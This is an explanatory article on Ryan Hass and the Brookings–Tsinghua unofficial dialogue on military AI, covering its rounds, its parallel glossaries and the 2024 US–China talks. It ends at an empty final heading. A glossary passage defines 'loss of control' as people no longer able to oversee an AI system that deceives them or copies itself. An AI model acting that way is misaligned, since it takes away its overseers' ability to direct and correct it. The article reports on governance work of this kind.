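# Ryan Hass and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

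## Ryan Hass's route from the White House to AI, 2013–2019

Ryan Hass is a former American diplomat who directs the China center at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Since October 2019 he has taken part in unofficial talks on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The talks do not bind the American or Chinese government, but they began more than four years before the two governments held their own dedicated meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Hass has written regularly about what the two governments should discuss.

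Hass came to AI through China policy. The CV in his official Brookings biography, *Ryan Hass* (2025), lists two years of Mandarin training and three years in the political section of the US embassy in Beijing. From 2013 to 2017 he was director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign policy for the president. According to the biography, he advised President Barack Obama there and coordinated how government departments carried out policy toward the region.

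As part of the job, Hass joined the US delegations for Obama's state visit to Beijing in 2014 and Xi Jinping's to Washington in 2015. R. David Edelman, a technology policy specialist at MIT who also takes part in the talks with Tsinghua, told Hass in a Brookings podcast, *From Geneva* (2026), that Hass had "functionally" run Xi's visit. Edelman is a friend of Hass, who co-hosts the show, so he may have been generous. His claim is plausible because Hass was the NSC's China director, but the biography lists only a place in the delegation. Also in 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that governments should not hack to steal commercial secrets, a deal Hass later cited as a precedent when he wrote about AI.

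Hass returned briefly to the State Department, then joined Brookings in 2017. He has directed its John L. Thornton China Center since July 2023, holds a chair in Taiwan studies there, and advises the consultancies McLarty Associates and the Scowcroft Group.

### Brookings, CISS and Track II

Brookings is a nonprofit whose researchers write about public policy. Individuals, foundations, companies and governments fund it. It reviews prospective foreign donors and bars its staff from any activity that would require them to register as foreign agents. Its publications express only their authors' views.

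The Chinese host of the talks is younger than Brookings and closer to the state. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua dates from November 7, 2018, according to CISS's *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026), and one of its aims is to offer policy suggestions to decision-makers. By its own description, CISS "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". A deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee heads the management committee listed on CISS's website. So although neither side's participants represent their government, the Chinese side is rather less independent of the state.

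Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Track II talks are between experts and former officials, who cannot commit any government to anything. In Track 1.5, a hybrid of the two, serving officials join the experts but speak in a personal capacity, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP).

Governments put up with Track II, and sometimes welcome it, because their own officials find it hard to think aloud. If a serving diplomat floats an idea, the other side may take it for an offer. If a retired diplomat does so and it goes badly, the government can truthfully say it had no part in it. Edelman, speaking to Hass, called this "total deniability". He also said that people in government don't have time to spend a hundred hours on a dialogue or write fifty-page studies of every question.

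*The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015), by Peter Jones of the University of Ottawa, traces the term "Track II" to the US diplomat Joseph Montville in the early 1980s. By then, Americans and Soviets had been meeting unofficially for years through groups such as the Pugwash conferences, and some of their ideas ended up in arms control agreements. Israelis and Palestinians also made early contacts through Track II, when Israeli law forbade its citizens to meet members of the Palestine Liberation Organization. Jones thinks years of unofficial talks with Iranians probably did not cause the 2015 nuclear deal, but they meant that the negotiators already knew each other and each other's worries.

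Ideas get back to governments informally. A participant in a different US–China Track II on AI, which met in Thailand, told DefenseScoop (2024) that former officials "basically debrief over a beer" with their old colleagues. That only works if the old colleagues still trust them. Jones describes what practitioners call the autonomy dilemma, in which well-connected participants can get an idea heard but tend to think like the officials they used to be, while outsiders think more freely but nobody in government listens to them.

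Officials have other reasons to be wary of Track II talks. George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of the 1980s, more than once had his department tell a foreign government that Washington was not involved in a Track II initiative. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that talks on AI could also spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or accidentally disclose what one side's systems can do.

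### The January 2019 paper

Nine months before the talks with CISS began, Hass and Zach Balin, a senior research assistant at the Thornton Center, published *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*. The paper went against the mood in Washington. In July 2017 China had announced a national plan to catch up in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. That November Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, described a new "Sputnik moment" (Cohen, 2017, *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia*, CNN). Under President Donald Trump, US foreign policy had come to center on rivalry between great powers, and comparisons with the Cold War appeared almost daily.

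Hass and Balin accept that the United States and China are rivals and that the United States should guard its key technologies. They quote with approval the "small yard, high fence" rule of the former defense secretary Robert Gates, which means protecting a few things fiercely. But they argue that the "arms race" picture has "done more to conceal than clarify", partly because it obscures how far both countries are pulling away from everybody else. If every Chinese advance counts as an American loss, neither government has a reason to coordinate on shared problems or learn from the other's mistakes. The picture also encourages Washington to separate the two technology sectors, which they think would hurt American firms because so much research and investment crosses the Pacific.

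The evidence for the two-country lead was a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that the United States and China would capture 70 percent of the $15.7 trillion AI might add to the world economy by 2030, and a count of roughly 4,500 AI companies, half of them American and a third Chinese. Those figures predate the changes large language models brought to the industry and are too old to use now. The claim that the two countries lead has held up better. In July 2026 Hass still called them "the two dominant actors" in AI. American companies make the strongest models, with Chinese ones some months behind, and a Brookings commentary from the spring of 2024 gave the United States "a notable lead" in AI for national security. The countries' interdependence has held up less well, and by October 2025 Hass was telling Nikkei Asia that Washington and Beijing were each working to rely less on the other,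 which is close to the outcome he and Balin had warned against.

Hass and Balin expected AI to strain U.S.–China relations in several areas, and they worried most about its military uses. The two countries were already in a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes to feel safer make the other feel less safe and respond in kind. AI in weapons could make this worse by giving each side more reason to hide its capabilities. They imagined a clash in the South China Sea in which robotic and AI-enabled systems escalate the fight quickly, because the technology has advanced faster than the procedures for keeping people in charge of decisions. They wanted the two governments to start working out limits on AI in warfare and suggested looking at how norms had developed around the Chemical Weapons Convention.

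In trade, they feared that the world would split into an American technology zone and a Chinese one, leaving both countries with smaller markets. They saw the contest over 5G mobile networks as an early sign of this split. In politics, they feared Chinese exports of surveillance methods to other governments and AI-assisted election interference, though they noted that no public evidence showed China interfering in US politics this way.

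Hass and Balin offer the 2015 hacking deal as proof that the two presidents can agree to put a type of conduct off limits. They acknowledge that the precedent is shaky, because reports had already surfaced that China was hacking for commercial gain again. Years later, the newsletter ChinaTalk identified a flaw in the deal's design. The pledge covered theft intended to help companies, and neither side trusts the other to judge intent. Any promise about how a military will use its software could have the same problem.

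Because of the ill will over hacking, Hass and Balin proposed that talks on political interference begin at the unofficial Track II level and move into official channels later. For military AI, they asked for direct and authoritative communication between the governments. But the dialogue that Brookings and CISS started that October addressed military AI unofficially.

They thought cooperation would be easiest on social questions, where both countries faced the same disruption. The estimates they collected ranged from an OECD finding that 10 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation to the investor Kai-Fu Lee's prediction that the United States would be technically able to automate 40 to 50 percent of jobs within twenty years. Neither government knew how to respond. The two countries could also share data and experience on medical diagnosis, weather modeling or illegal fishing,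 and agree on standards for products such as driverless cars.

The paper ends with four recommendations, and only the first requires action from Beijing. Leaders on both sides should say publicly that they mean to manage competition over AI and encourage cooperation where both would gain, which would also prompt experts in the two countries to take up the subject. The other three are for the United States: keep Chinese progress in perspective, build on US strengths in education, immigration and investment, and work with allies to harmonize export controls and limit the transfer of sensitive technology to China. These are fairly competitive measures for a paper that opposes zero-sum thinking, but Hass and Balin argue that a United States that feels itself falling behind will be less willing to compare notes with China.

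### The March 2019 panel

On March 12, 2019, Hass took these arguments to a public panel, recorded in Brookings' *How China and the U.S. Are Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Intel helped pay for the event, and one of its lawyers spoke on the panel. Hass called AI "an accelerant of rivalry and tension rather than a shock absorber", and said he hoped the danger of rapid escalation would push both countries to think about "rules of the road" for its military use.

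Hass called the relationship he wanted "competitive interdependence", a phrase he later used in the subtitle of his 2021 book *Stronger*. In his view, the two countries are rivals, but each depends on the other enough that unlimited rivalry would injure both, so the competition needs guardrails. He argued that the United States should deter China from undermining US alliances and from building an exclusive sphere of influence in Asia, and should keep outpacing China in technology. When an audience member asked why so little of the defense budget went to computer-based systems, Hass answered that Beijing would welcome the trend. He said Chinese planners expected the United States to stay committed to aircraft carriers and other legacy weapons, and saw AI as their chance to leapfrog it.

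*Cooperation on AI urged by US expert* (Zhao, 2019), an article in the state-run China Daily, reported the speech's points about guardrails and shared opportunities but left out those about deterring and outpacing China.

### The case for a race

Some of the opposition was at Brookings itself. In late 2017 John R. Allen, a retired Marine general, and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain published *The next space race is artificial intelligence*. They warned that the United States risked losing the race, and wanted more research money and more green cards for experts. Allen sat on the board of Husain's company and became president of Brookings that November, as Brookings (2017) had announced. Hass and Balin cite another essay by Allen and Husain in their footnotes.

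Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made the fullest case in *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (August 2020), an essay Allison had published in an earlier form in 2019. They argued that China was already a peer. Chinese startups received five of every ten venture capital dollars invested in AI in 2018, while American startups received four, and China was graduating almost three times as many computer scientists as the United States. They expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for five years and China to pass it soon after.

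Allison and Schmidt are concerned with war as well as market share. In their account, a pilot has to observe, orient, decide and act, and the pilot who does this faster wins. Software can do it many times faster than any person, so a military that declines to use AI loses to one that does. Nuclear rivalry eventually reached a plateau, because once both sides could retaliate, extra warheads gave little advantage. Allison and Schmidt looked for a similar plateau in AI and could not find one. If there is none, coming second stays dangerous indefinitely, so they argue that the United States "can and must win".

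Hass had answered this kind of argument before Allison and Schmidt's essay appeared, partly by questioning China's prospects. The Chinese "aren't 10 feet tall", he told the panel. He said that state money on that scale can feed bubbles, that the Party interferes in business decisions, and that foreign suppliers might cut China off. China had poured money into high-speed rail and then commercial aircraft, he noted, but became a world leader only in rail. His doubts have held up so far, since by Allison and Schmidt's timetable China should be overtaking the United States about now.

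The other part, Hass and Balin's conclusion that neither country will be able to dominate the other or impose its will, "at least in peacetime conditions", is harder to defend. Allison and Schmidt's argument is mostly about war, and the 2019 paper gives no reason to think that a large lead in military AI wouldn't decide one. Hass instead points to how such a war might start. The speed that wins a dogfight also leaves people less time to stop an accidental clash from spreading, whoever is ahead. Allison and Schmidt worried about this too. They pointed to the hotlines and arms control treaties of the Cold War and urged Americans and Chinese to explore safer alternatives to an unconstrained race.

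## How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was set up and run

In July 2019, CISS ran a special session on AI at the eighth World Peace Forum, which Tsinghua hosted. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could start a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS who took part from the beginning, gave this account in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a Brookings webinar about the dialogue's first five years. The first round took place in Beijing in October 2019.

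Several people have some claim to be founders of the dialogue, but none of the accounts cited here describes Hass as one. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, credit Fu and John Allen, the president of Brookings. Allen had previously warned that the United States might lose the AI race, but in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), he and Fu wrote that "a runaway arms race is not inevitable". At the webinar, Hass described Chris Meserole, who had directed Brookings' work on AI, as "one of the key drivers" of the project. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for it, traced it to a talk with "a very senior leader". These accounts are compatible, since a project like this needs a donor, the heads of two institutions and somebody to do the work.

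Meserole gave two reasons for starting the dialogue. First, he feared an arms race that would end in a war neither side wanted. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had recently beaten the best human players of the board game Go, and people in both capitals were talking about an AI race, but the two governments barely discussed it with each other. Second, he thought norms on nuclear weapons had begun between two superpowers and later spread to other countries, and he wanted to try the same sequence with AI.

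In the 2026 Brookings podcast, Edelman pointed out to Hass a weakness in the nuclear comparison, which is that private companies largely invented AI and no state has a monopoly on it. Two governments that reach an agreement still have to get their companies to cooperate.

Xiao described more modest hopes on the Chinese side. CISS wanted a channel of communication and fewer misunderstandings, and thought scholars should do preparatory work while the governments were not ready to talk directly. Xiao believes the dialogue met those aims, though tension between the two countries limited its progress.

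### Money and members

Two private foundations, Minderoo in Australia and the Berggruen Institute in the United States, funded the dialogue. Fu and Allen also list both among the organizers. Forrest told the webinar that AI should let militaries strike decision-makers and spare civilians, under the slogan "no harm to citizens". Colin Kahl, who introduced him, reminded the audience that speakers gave only their own views. The slogan does not appear in either side's glossary.

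Fu and Allen helped lead the first three rounds. Kahl, a former undersecretary of defense for policy under President Joe Biden, had headed the American delegation for about two years by January 2025. On the Chinese side, Xiao and another deputy director, Chen Qi, have shared the closing remarks with Kahl. CISS's director, Da Wei, spoke at the November 2025 round.

The American team has included Edelman, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic spoke at the tenth round. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists the Chinese team as including a military lawyer, a cybersecurity specialist, two retired senior colonels and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

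The talks are Track II because participants cannot commit their governments, but their official ties bring them close to Track 1.5. Two academics from China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, worked on the Chinese glossary. A researcher from the US National Defense University, which belongs to the Pentagon, co-moderated the session on terms at the tenth round. According to Xiao and Zhu, both think tanks also invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments. These ties give ideas a more regular route into government than informal conversations with former colleagues.

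Hass's role is easiest to follow from 2024. He moderated the session on the dialogue's next phase at the tenth round (CISS, 2024) and the session on follow-up plans and US–China cooperation on AI at the eleventh (CISS, 2024). Since both sessions dealt with what the group should do next, he probably has some say in its direction. But when he moderated the January 2025 webinar, he thanked Kahl for leading the dialogue and said that it "wouldn't happen without him". He and Kahl have also written about the talks together. In 2026 Hass spoke of "the seven years of us doing this dialogue", which suggests he has taken part since the beginning or soon after.

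### Fourteen rounds

| Round | Date | Place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2019 | Beijing | AI-enabled weapons: forbidden targets and data, human oversight, international norms |
| 2 | February 2020 | Munich | The same |
| 3 | October 2020 | Online | The same |
| 4–8 | Between October 2020 and February 2024 | Online and in third countries | Confidence-building measures, scenarios, terms |
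| 9 | February 2024 | Munich | First six glossary terms |
| 10 | June 2024 | Bali | 23 terms, AI companies, the official AI dialogue, a crisis simulation |
| 11 | October 2024 | Venice | Risks from advanced AI, disinformation |
| 12 | February 2025 | Munich | Terms for AI risks |
| 13 | November 2025 | Dubai | Tiers of risk, loss of control, AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, nuclear and biological risks |

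The total still stood at fourteen in June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Xiao and Zhu wrote that the teams kept up two rounds a year even when relations between the countries were at their worst, which is roughly consistent with the nine rounds held in a little over four years. Hass remembers progress as "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and others moving things forward a lot.

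In the first three rounds, the two teams agreed on a few points. AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the rules that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and keep civilian harm proportionate. Such weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and the talks should continue. The Chinese experts also proposed grading weapons on a five-step scale from semi-automated to fully automated. Few people at such a meeting would have opposed the agreed points, and the "or" between oversight and control obscured a disagreement that the glossary later revealed.

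The subject gradually widened from weapons to AI systems in general. According to CISS (2025), experts at the thirteenth round sorted AI risks into tiers and worked through scenarios about non-state actors and AI systems that behave inconsistently. At the fourteenth, CISS (2026) reported, more than forty people discussed how to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions. Members of both teams have also published joint papers, including one on military AI crises led by Sisson and one on non-state actors led by Kyle Chan of Brookings.

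### Secrecy, memos and games

At first the teams told the public nothing. Meserole said this let people speak without worrying about how their remarks would look in print. Hass and Kahl wrote in an April 2024 Brookings article that discretion was also meant to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. Fu and Allen described the talks publicly in December 2020, fourteen months after the first round, though Meserole remembered the silence as lasting "a few years".

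The organizers also left time for dinners and private conversations, which Meserole admitted sounds basic but thought was very effective. Luckily, the teams had met twice in person before the pandemic forced them online, so participants already knew each other. Meserole called the result a "high trust" setting, though he was talking about a few dozen people. Edelman says the talks rest on "mutual interest" because the governments do not trust each other.

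Before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged memos on how each understood the topics. Meserole thought the most useful memos dealt with failure modes, the particular ways an AI system can go wrong. For instance, an enemy might corrupt the data a targeting system learns from so that the system mistakes civilians for soldiers.

The memos were meant to counter a specific argument for fielding military AI quickly: that the other side doesn't understand how these systems fail and won't bother with safeguards, so careful testing only causes delay. That argument is harder to make when the other side has just sent over its own list of failures. Meserole believes the memos succeeded, and they probably did among the people who read them. But scholars and retired officers don't decide when a weapon is ready, and a government can know exactly how a system fails and still deploy it early because it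 is afraid of falling behind.

The teams next discussed scenarios, which they invented because, Xiao and Zhu explain, there were few real cases of military AI to discuss. The scenarios covered lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle. Schneider, who designed many of the American scenarios, began with simple hypotheticals about accidents and disinformation. Her first attempt also included AI and nuclear weapons, and she was surprised that the group could discuss that topic.

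Schneider deliberately did not say which country had the accident, so that everyone could ask how it happened and what each government would need to know in the next hour. If the drone that fired by mistake were Chinese, the Chinese experts would have to defend it and the Americans would have to complain. The two sides took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider found that the subjects they chose showed what each side feared most.

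When the group met in person, it moved on to games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. One concerned a conventional war in which an AI-enabled mistake leads to unintended escalation. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist on the Chinese side, said the games helped him see how AI can give commanders better information faster while also creating uncertainty that leads to escalation. He recalled that nobody wanted events to get out of control, and almost everyone kept insisting on a human in the loop.

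I would expect that result from the design, though.

Schneider acknowledged that games can be designed around competition, and that she used these to bring out dangers the two countries share. Using anonymous countries and mixed teams removes most of the reasons for conflict. The games are decent evidence that American and Chinese experts can agree on what a dangerous accident looks like, but weak evidence of how either government would behave after a real one. Schneider said the games also exposed points on which the two sides disagreed or misread each other.

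### The glossary

The teams kept finding that they used the same words for different things, so they set up a working group on terms. They had an encouraging precedent in nuclear policy, where the five recognized nuclear powers published a joint glossary in 2022 after what Xiao called ten years of difficult discussions.

The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42. CISS's 2024 report counts 25 of these as "achieving joint interpretation", and Xiao and Zhu write of "consensus on 25 terms". "Consensus" is too strong if it means shared definitions, because each side wrote its own list, and Hass and Kahl explained that the teams deliberately avoided "the lowest common denominator of a shared definition". They compared the definitions each government's agencies had already published.

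Brookings (2024) published the American glossary online on August 30, 2024. The Chinese counterpart is CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the teams exchanged 20 terms about risk at the twelfth round and then each defined nine of them. Brookings added nine terms in March 2025 and one more, "loss of control", in January 2026. The American definitions are drawn from government documents where possible, but Brookings does not present any of them as official.

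Some entries hardly differ. On unmanned systems the two lists match almost word for word. The entries for autonomous weapons are much further apart.

The American entry, which comes from a Pentagon directive, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator could override it. The definition covers the weapon's capabilities and does not address whether anyone should have it.

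The Chinese glossary draws on a paper that Beijing submitted to United Nations talks in 2022, and it sorts autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should ban, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has at least five traits:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
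- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops in ways that people cannot predict.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control, and people can intervene at any time.

A drone might search for enemy radars and attack whichever one it finds, though its crew could still call it back. The Americans would clearly consider it an autonomous weapon. It would not meet the Chinese definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, because the crew can stop it. Whether it is acceptable depends on whether the ability to call it back counts as human control, which the glossary does not specify.

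An American negotiator who hears that China wants to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons should therefore ask what the ban would cover. If a weapon must have all five traits to count as unacceptable, which is the natural reading, the ban would cover almost nothing. Few commanders would want a weapon that they can't stop and that kills indiscriminately, so Beijing could sign such a ban without giving up much. A Chinese negotiator learns that Americans who talk about autonomous weapons may mean systems they consider legitimate.

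The positions are partly reversed on "meaningful human control." The American entry, taken from a paper by the defense analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, requires people to make informed decisions about using a weapon, to know enough to judge that the attack is lawful, and to be properly trained on a well-tested system. A commander could meet these requirements before launch, so the radar-hunting drone could satisfy this definition. It would not satisfy the Chinese entry, which calls for human confirmation at critical points, including just before the strike.

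The Chinese wording is stricter here, but it comes with a disclaimer that the phrase "is not an official military term", and it does not bind the Chinese military. The Pentagon's directive sets a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The two governments could therefore sign a statement about human control of weapons with quite different ideas of what they had promised.

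The newest term, "loss of control", has a similar problem. The Americans use it to mean that people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system, perhaps because it deceives them or copies itself. The Chinese definition, in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), also covers a system that fails to pursue the goals people intended. One of its subheadings covers terrorists who use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which Americans would normally call misuse. Before promising to warn each other about any loss of control, the two governments would have to agree on which events to report.

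The Brookings glossary has a three-part entry for meaningful human control, so Jeong and Yeo are wrong about it when they complain in *Preventing Blind Trust* that the term is missing from the American terminology, although the Pentagon does prefer other words. They are right that the dialogue has not finalized a "mutually agreed glossary", but Brookings describes the project as "parallel glossaries", so the teams intended to keep their texts separate. Agreed definitions might have been less useful, because a compromise on autonomous weapons vague enough for both sides would have hidden the five traits and, with them, how narrow the Chinese ban is.

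Participants contributed to the misunderstanding. Forrest called the result "a common glossary", and Xiao had hoped at one stage for consensus on a joint one. A stronger criticism is that the published lists explain very little about why the definitions differ, though Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the working group, said the exercise was about "understanding why we define things differently". The lists give the definitions and their sources, but officials who were not in the room have to work out the differences themselves.

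## Hass's advice for official talks and what followed, 2023–January 2025

On November 15, 2023, while the Brookings and CISS teams were still working on their glossary, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at the Filoli estate near San Francisco that their governments would hold talks on AI. They did not quite agree on the purpose of the talks. According to the White House readout, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, they "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems". The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), did not mention risk. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement "a modest deliverable" and noted that nobody had explained what form the talks would take.

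In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he would seek a global agreement that AI could never authorize the use of nuclear weapons without a person involved in the decision, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Shortly before Woodside, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser told reporters that the White House wanted to raise the subject with Beijing, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). The White House got no pledge, and Sullivan would simply keep talking to Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

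Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* offers two explanations for the failure. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, so it was offering China nothing new. China may also have shown "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because a rival made it.

### The roadmap

In January 2024, Hass and Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who studies Chinese technology policy, published advice for the officials who would hold these talks. They warned in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* that without common objectives, the new channel could become "another forum for ritual airing of grievances".

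Webster and Hass's main complaint was that the term "AI" was too vague. In US–China meetings it could mean self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, facial recognition, ChatGPT or "a potential robot apocalypse". Two delegations could agree to discuss AI and arrive with no topic in common. Webster and Hass wanted officials to pick a few specific problems on which the two countries could reduce a danger or gain something.

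The hardest of these was military. Both armed forces already used software that counts as AI, such as autopilots, computer vision for targeting and pattern recognition for intelligence work, so Webster and Hass thought it pointless to ask either side to give up military AI. They suggested that the governments work toward shared expectations about how rigorously to test a system before fielding it. For an early win, they proposed a common understanding that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions, roughly what Sullivan had just tried and failed to get.

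Webster and Hass also proposed work on data. American and Chinese researchers could do more about climate change and disease if they pooled their data, but each government worries about what the other might do with satellite imagery or human genomes. Privacy-enhancing techniques can let a developer train a model on sensitive data without seeing it. Governments won't rely on such techniques unless they trust them, so they wanted experts from both countries to develop standards that both governments would vet, starting with a few sectors where worries about data were blocking progress.

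The other practical subject was labelling, since both governments wanted the output of generative AI to carry a label or watermark. Videos cross borders, so a scheme that works in only one country does little good. The two sides could at least make their systems compatible.

Finally, Webster and Hass listed topics to leave out of the talks. China would want to discuss US export controls on advanced chips, but the Biden administration was not going to bargain over them. American officials would want to condemn China's use of machine learning for domestic surveillance, but doing so, "however justified", would be unproductive.

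This is sensible advice about running a meeting, but Beijing would have to give up more than Washington. The United States would lose a chance to complain, while China would lose the chance to contest a policy that was restricting its companies' access to computing power, and get some cooperation on data and watermarks in return. Webster and Hass don't really explain why Beijing should find that attractive.

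### Hass and Kahl's agenda

On April 5, 2024, with the official talks expected within weeks, Hass and Colin Kahl wrote a Brookings article about what the unofficial talks had achieved. They reported four understandings between the American and Chinese teams. Two were the points on international law and human oversight from the first three rounds. The teams also agreed that they needed a glossary, and that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. The nuclear understanding mattered most because the Chinese government had so far declined to make the same commitment.

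Hass and Kahl then proposed that the governments discuss how human oversight and judgment could prevent unintended escalation when militaries use AI. They also suggested discussing dangers both countries face, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, dams, power grids or air traffic control, and AI systems that help someone develop and release a dangerous pathogen. They hoped these discussions would lead to new confidence-building measures.

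They devoted a paragraph to deepfakes, asking how a government can tell where a fake video of its leader came from and whether another state meant it to spread. They also asked which channel the government should use to raise the matter. They took from cybersecurity the lesson that guidelines should be set early. They no longer mentioned data sharing, which had made up a third of the constructive agenda in January.

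Some participants in the dialogue did not expect the governments to take up the military part. Later that month Xiao and Zhu correctly predicted in writing that general AI governance would get onto the official agenda more easily than military AI, partly because the US election made American policy toward China uncertain.

### Geneva, May 14, 2024

The official AI dialogue took place in Geneva on May 14. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included people from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation with representatives from the ministries for science and industry, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its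 defense ministry.

According to a White House statement the day before, the Americans came to exchange views on the dangers of advanced AI and what each government was doing about them. The Chinese had broader aims. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), they wanted Washington to reverse its tightening limits on technology transfer and the United Nations to have a larger role in setting AI rules, and they proposed joint research projects.

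The meeting produced no joint statement or decisions. In its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese foreign ministry said China had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure, according to Geopolitechs's translation of its readout.

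So at least one of the subjects that Webster and Hass had wanted to exclude came up, and probably both did. China protested about export controls, and the American complaint about misuse may have referred to surveillance, though the White House did not specify. Governments write readouts partly for their own publics, and a few lines of protest can follow hours of useful talk. Sullivan concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the Geneva talks "didn't produce any significant results" but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed further work.

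Hass was much harsher. In the July 2026 Brookings podcast, he called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides had different expectations about the agenda and about what they would achieve. He had been out of government for seven years when the meeting took place and does not give his source, but the readouts support what he said about the agenda.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander give a different reason in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), also for Brookings. They think the conversation drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. This seems only partly right, since the leaders of the American team also held policy jobs and the Chinese delegation included the ministries that deal with technology. MacCarthy and Schonander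 also write that the meeting focused on military applications, which neither readout mentions.

Better preparation would have helped, but I doubt it could have done as much as Hass implies. Beijing's main grievance was about chips, which Washington refused to negotiate over. If diplomats had spent another three months on the agenda, they would have discovered this disagreement sooner and might have agreed to leave it out of the talks. China would still have needed some other reason to attend. The two governments did not hold a second meeting while Biden was president.

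### The nuclear statement

For most of 2024, the early win that Webster and Hass had suggested looked unlikely. On the day of the Geneva talks, Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, told the Associated Press that strict human control over nuclear weapons "seems a low bar to clear" (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). But China would not publicly commit to it. In September, about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul endorsed a nonbinding text on military AI that included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons, but China did not endorse it (AFP in Fortune, 2024, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*).

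Two months later, on November 16, Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that both countries should develop military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner". China's official summary made a similar point about nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

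The Lima statement is narrower than the text China had rejected in Seoul. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* quotes the Seoul text as calling for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the employment of nuclear weapons, while the Lima statement covers only the decision to use them. If software detects what looks like a missile attack, estimates its size, ranks the possible responses and gives a president six minutes to choose one, the president's choice satisfies the Lima statement, even though the software has shaped nearly everything the president knows about the apparent attack.

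Chinese members of the dialogue have noticed this. In the June 2026 CISS collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian argues that AI sits at many points in a long chain of people and machines, so its place in strategic systems is not simply a matter of "controlling the button". In the same collection, Sun Chenghao thinks that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that the two countries should look for red lines within those systems.

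MacCarthy and Schonander describe the statement as two parallel declarations, in which the governments negotiated the timing and setting but had each decided on the policy for their own reasons. It is not a treaty, and neither side gave anything up to get it. Asked about it in Lima, Sullivan said that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to an AI, but that two nuclear powers unable to agree on "basically anything" in this area posed a long-term risk (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who would take office in January, would carry out the agreement.

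### How much credit the dialogue deserves

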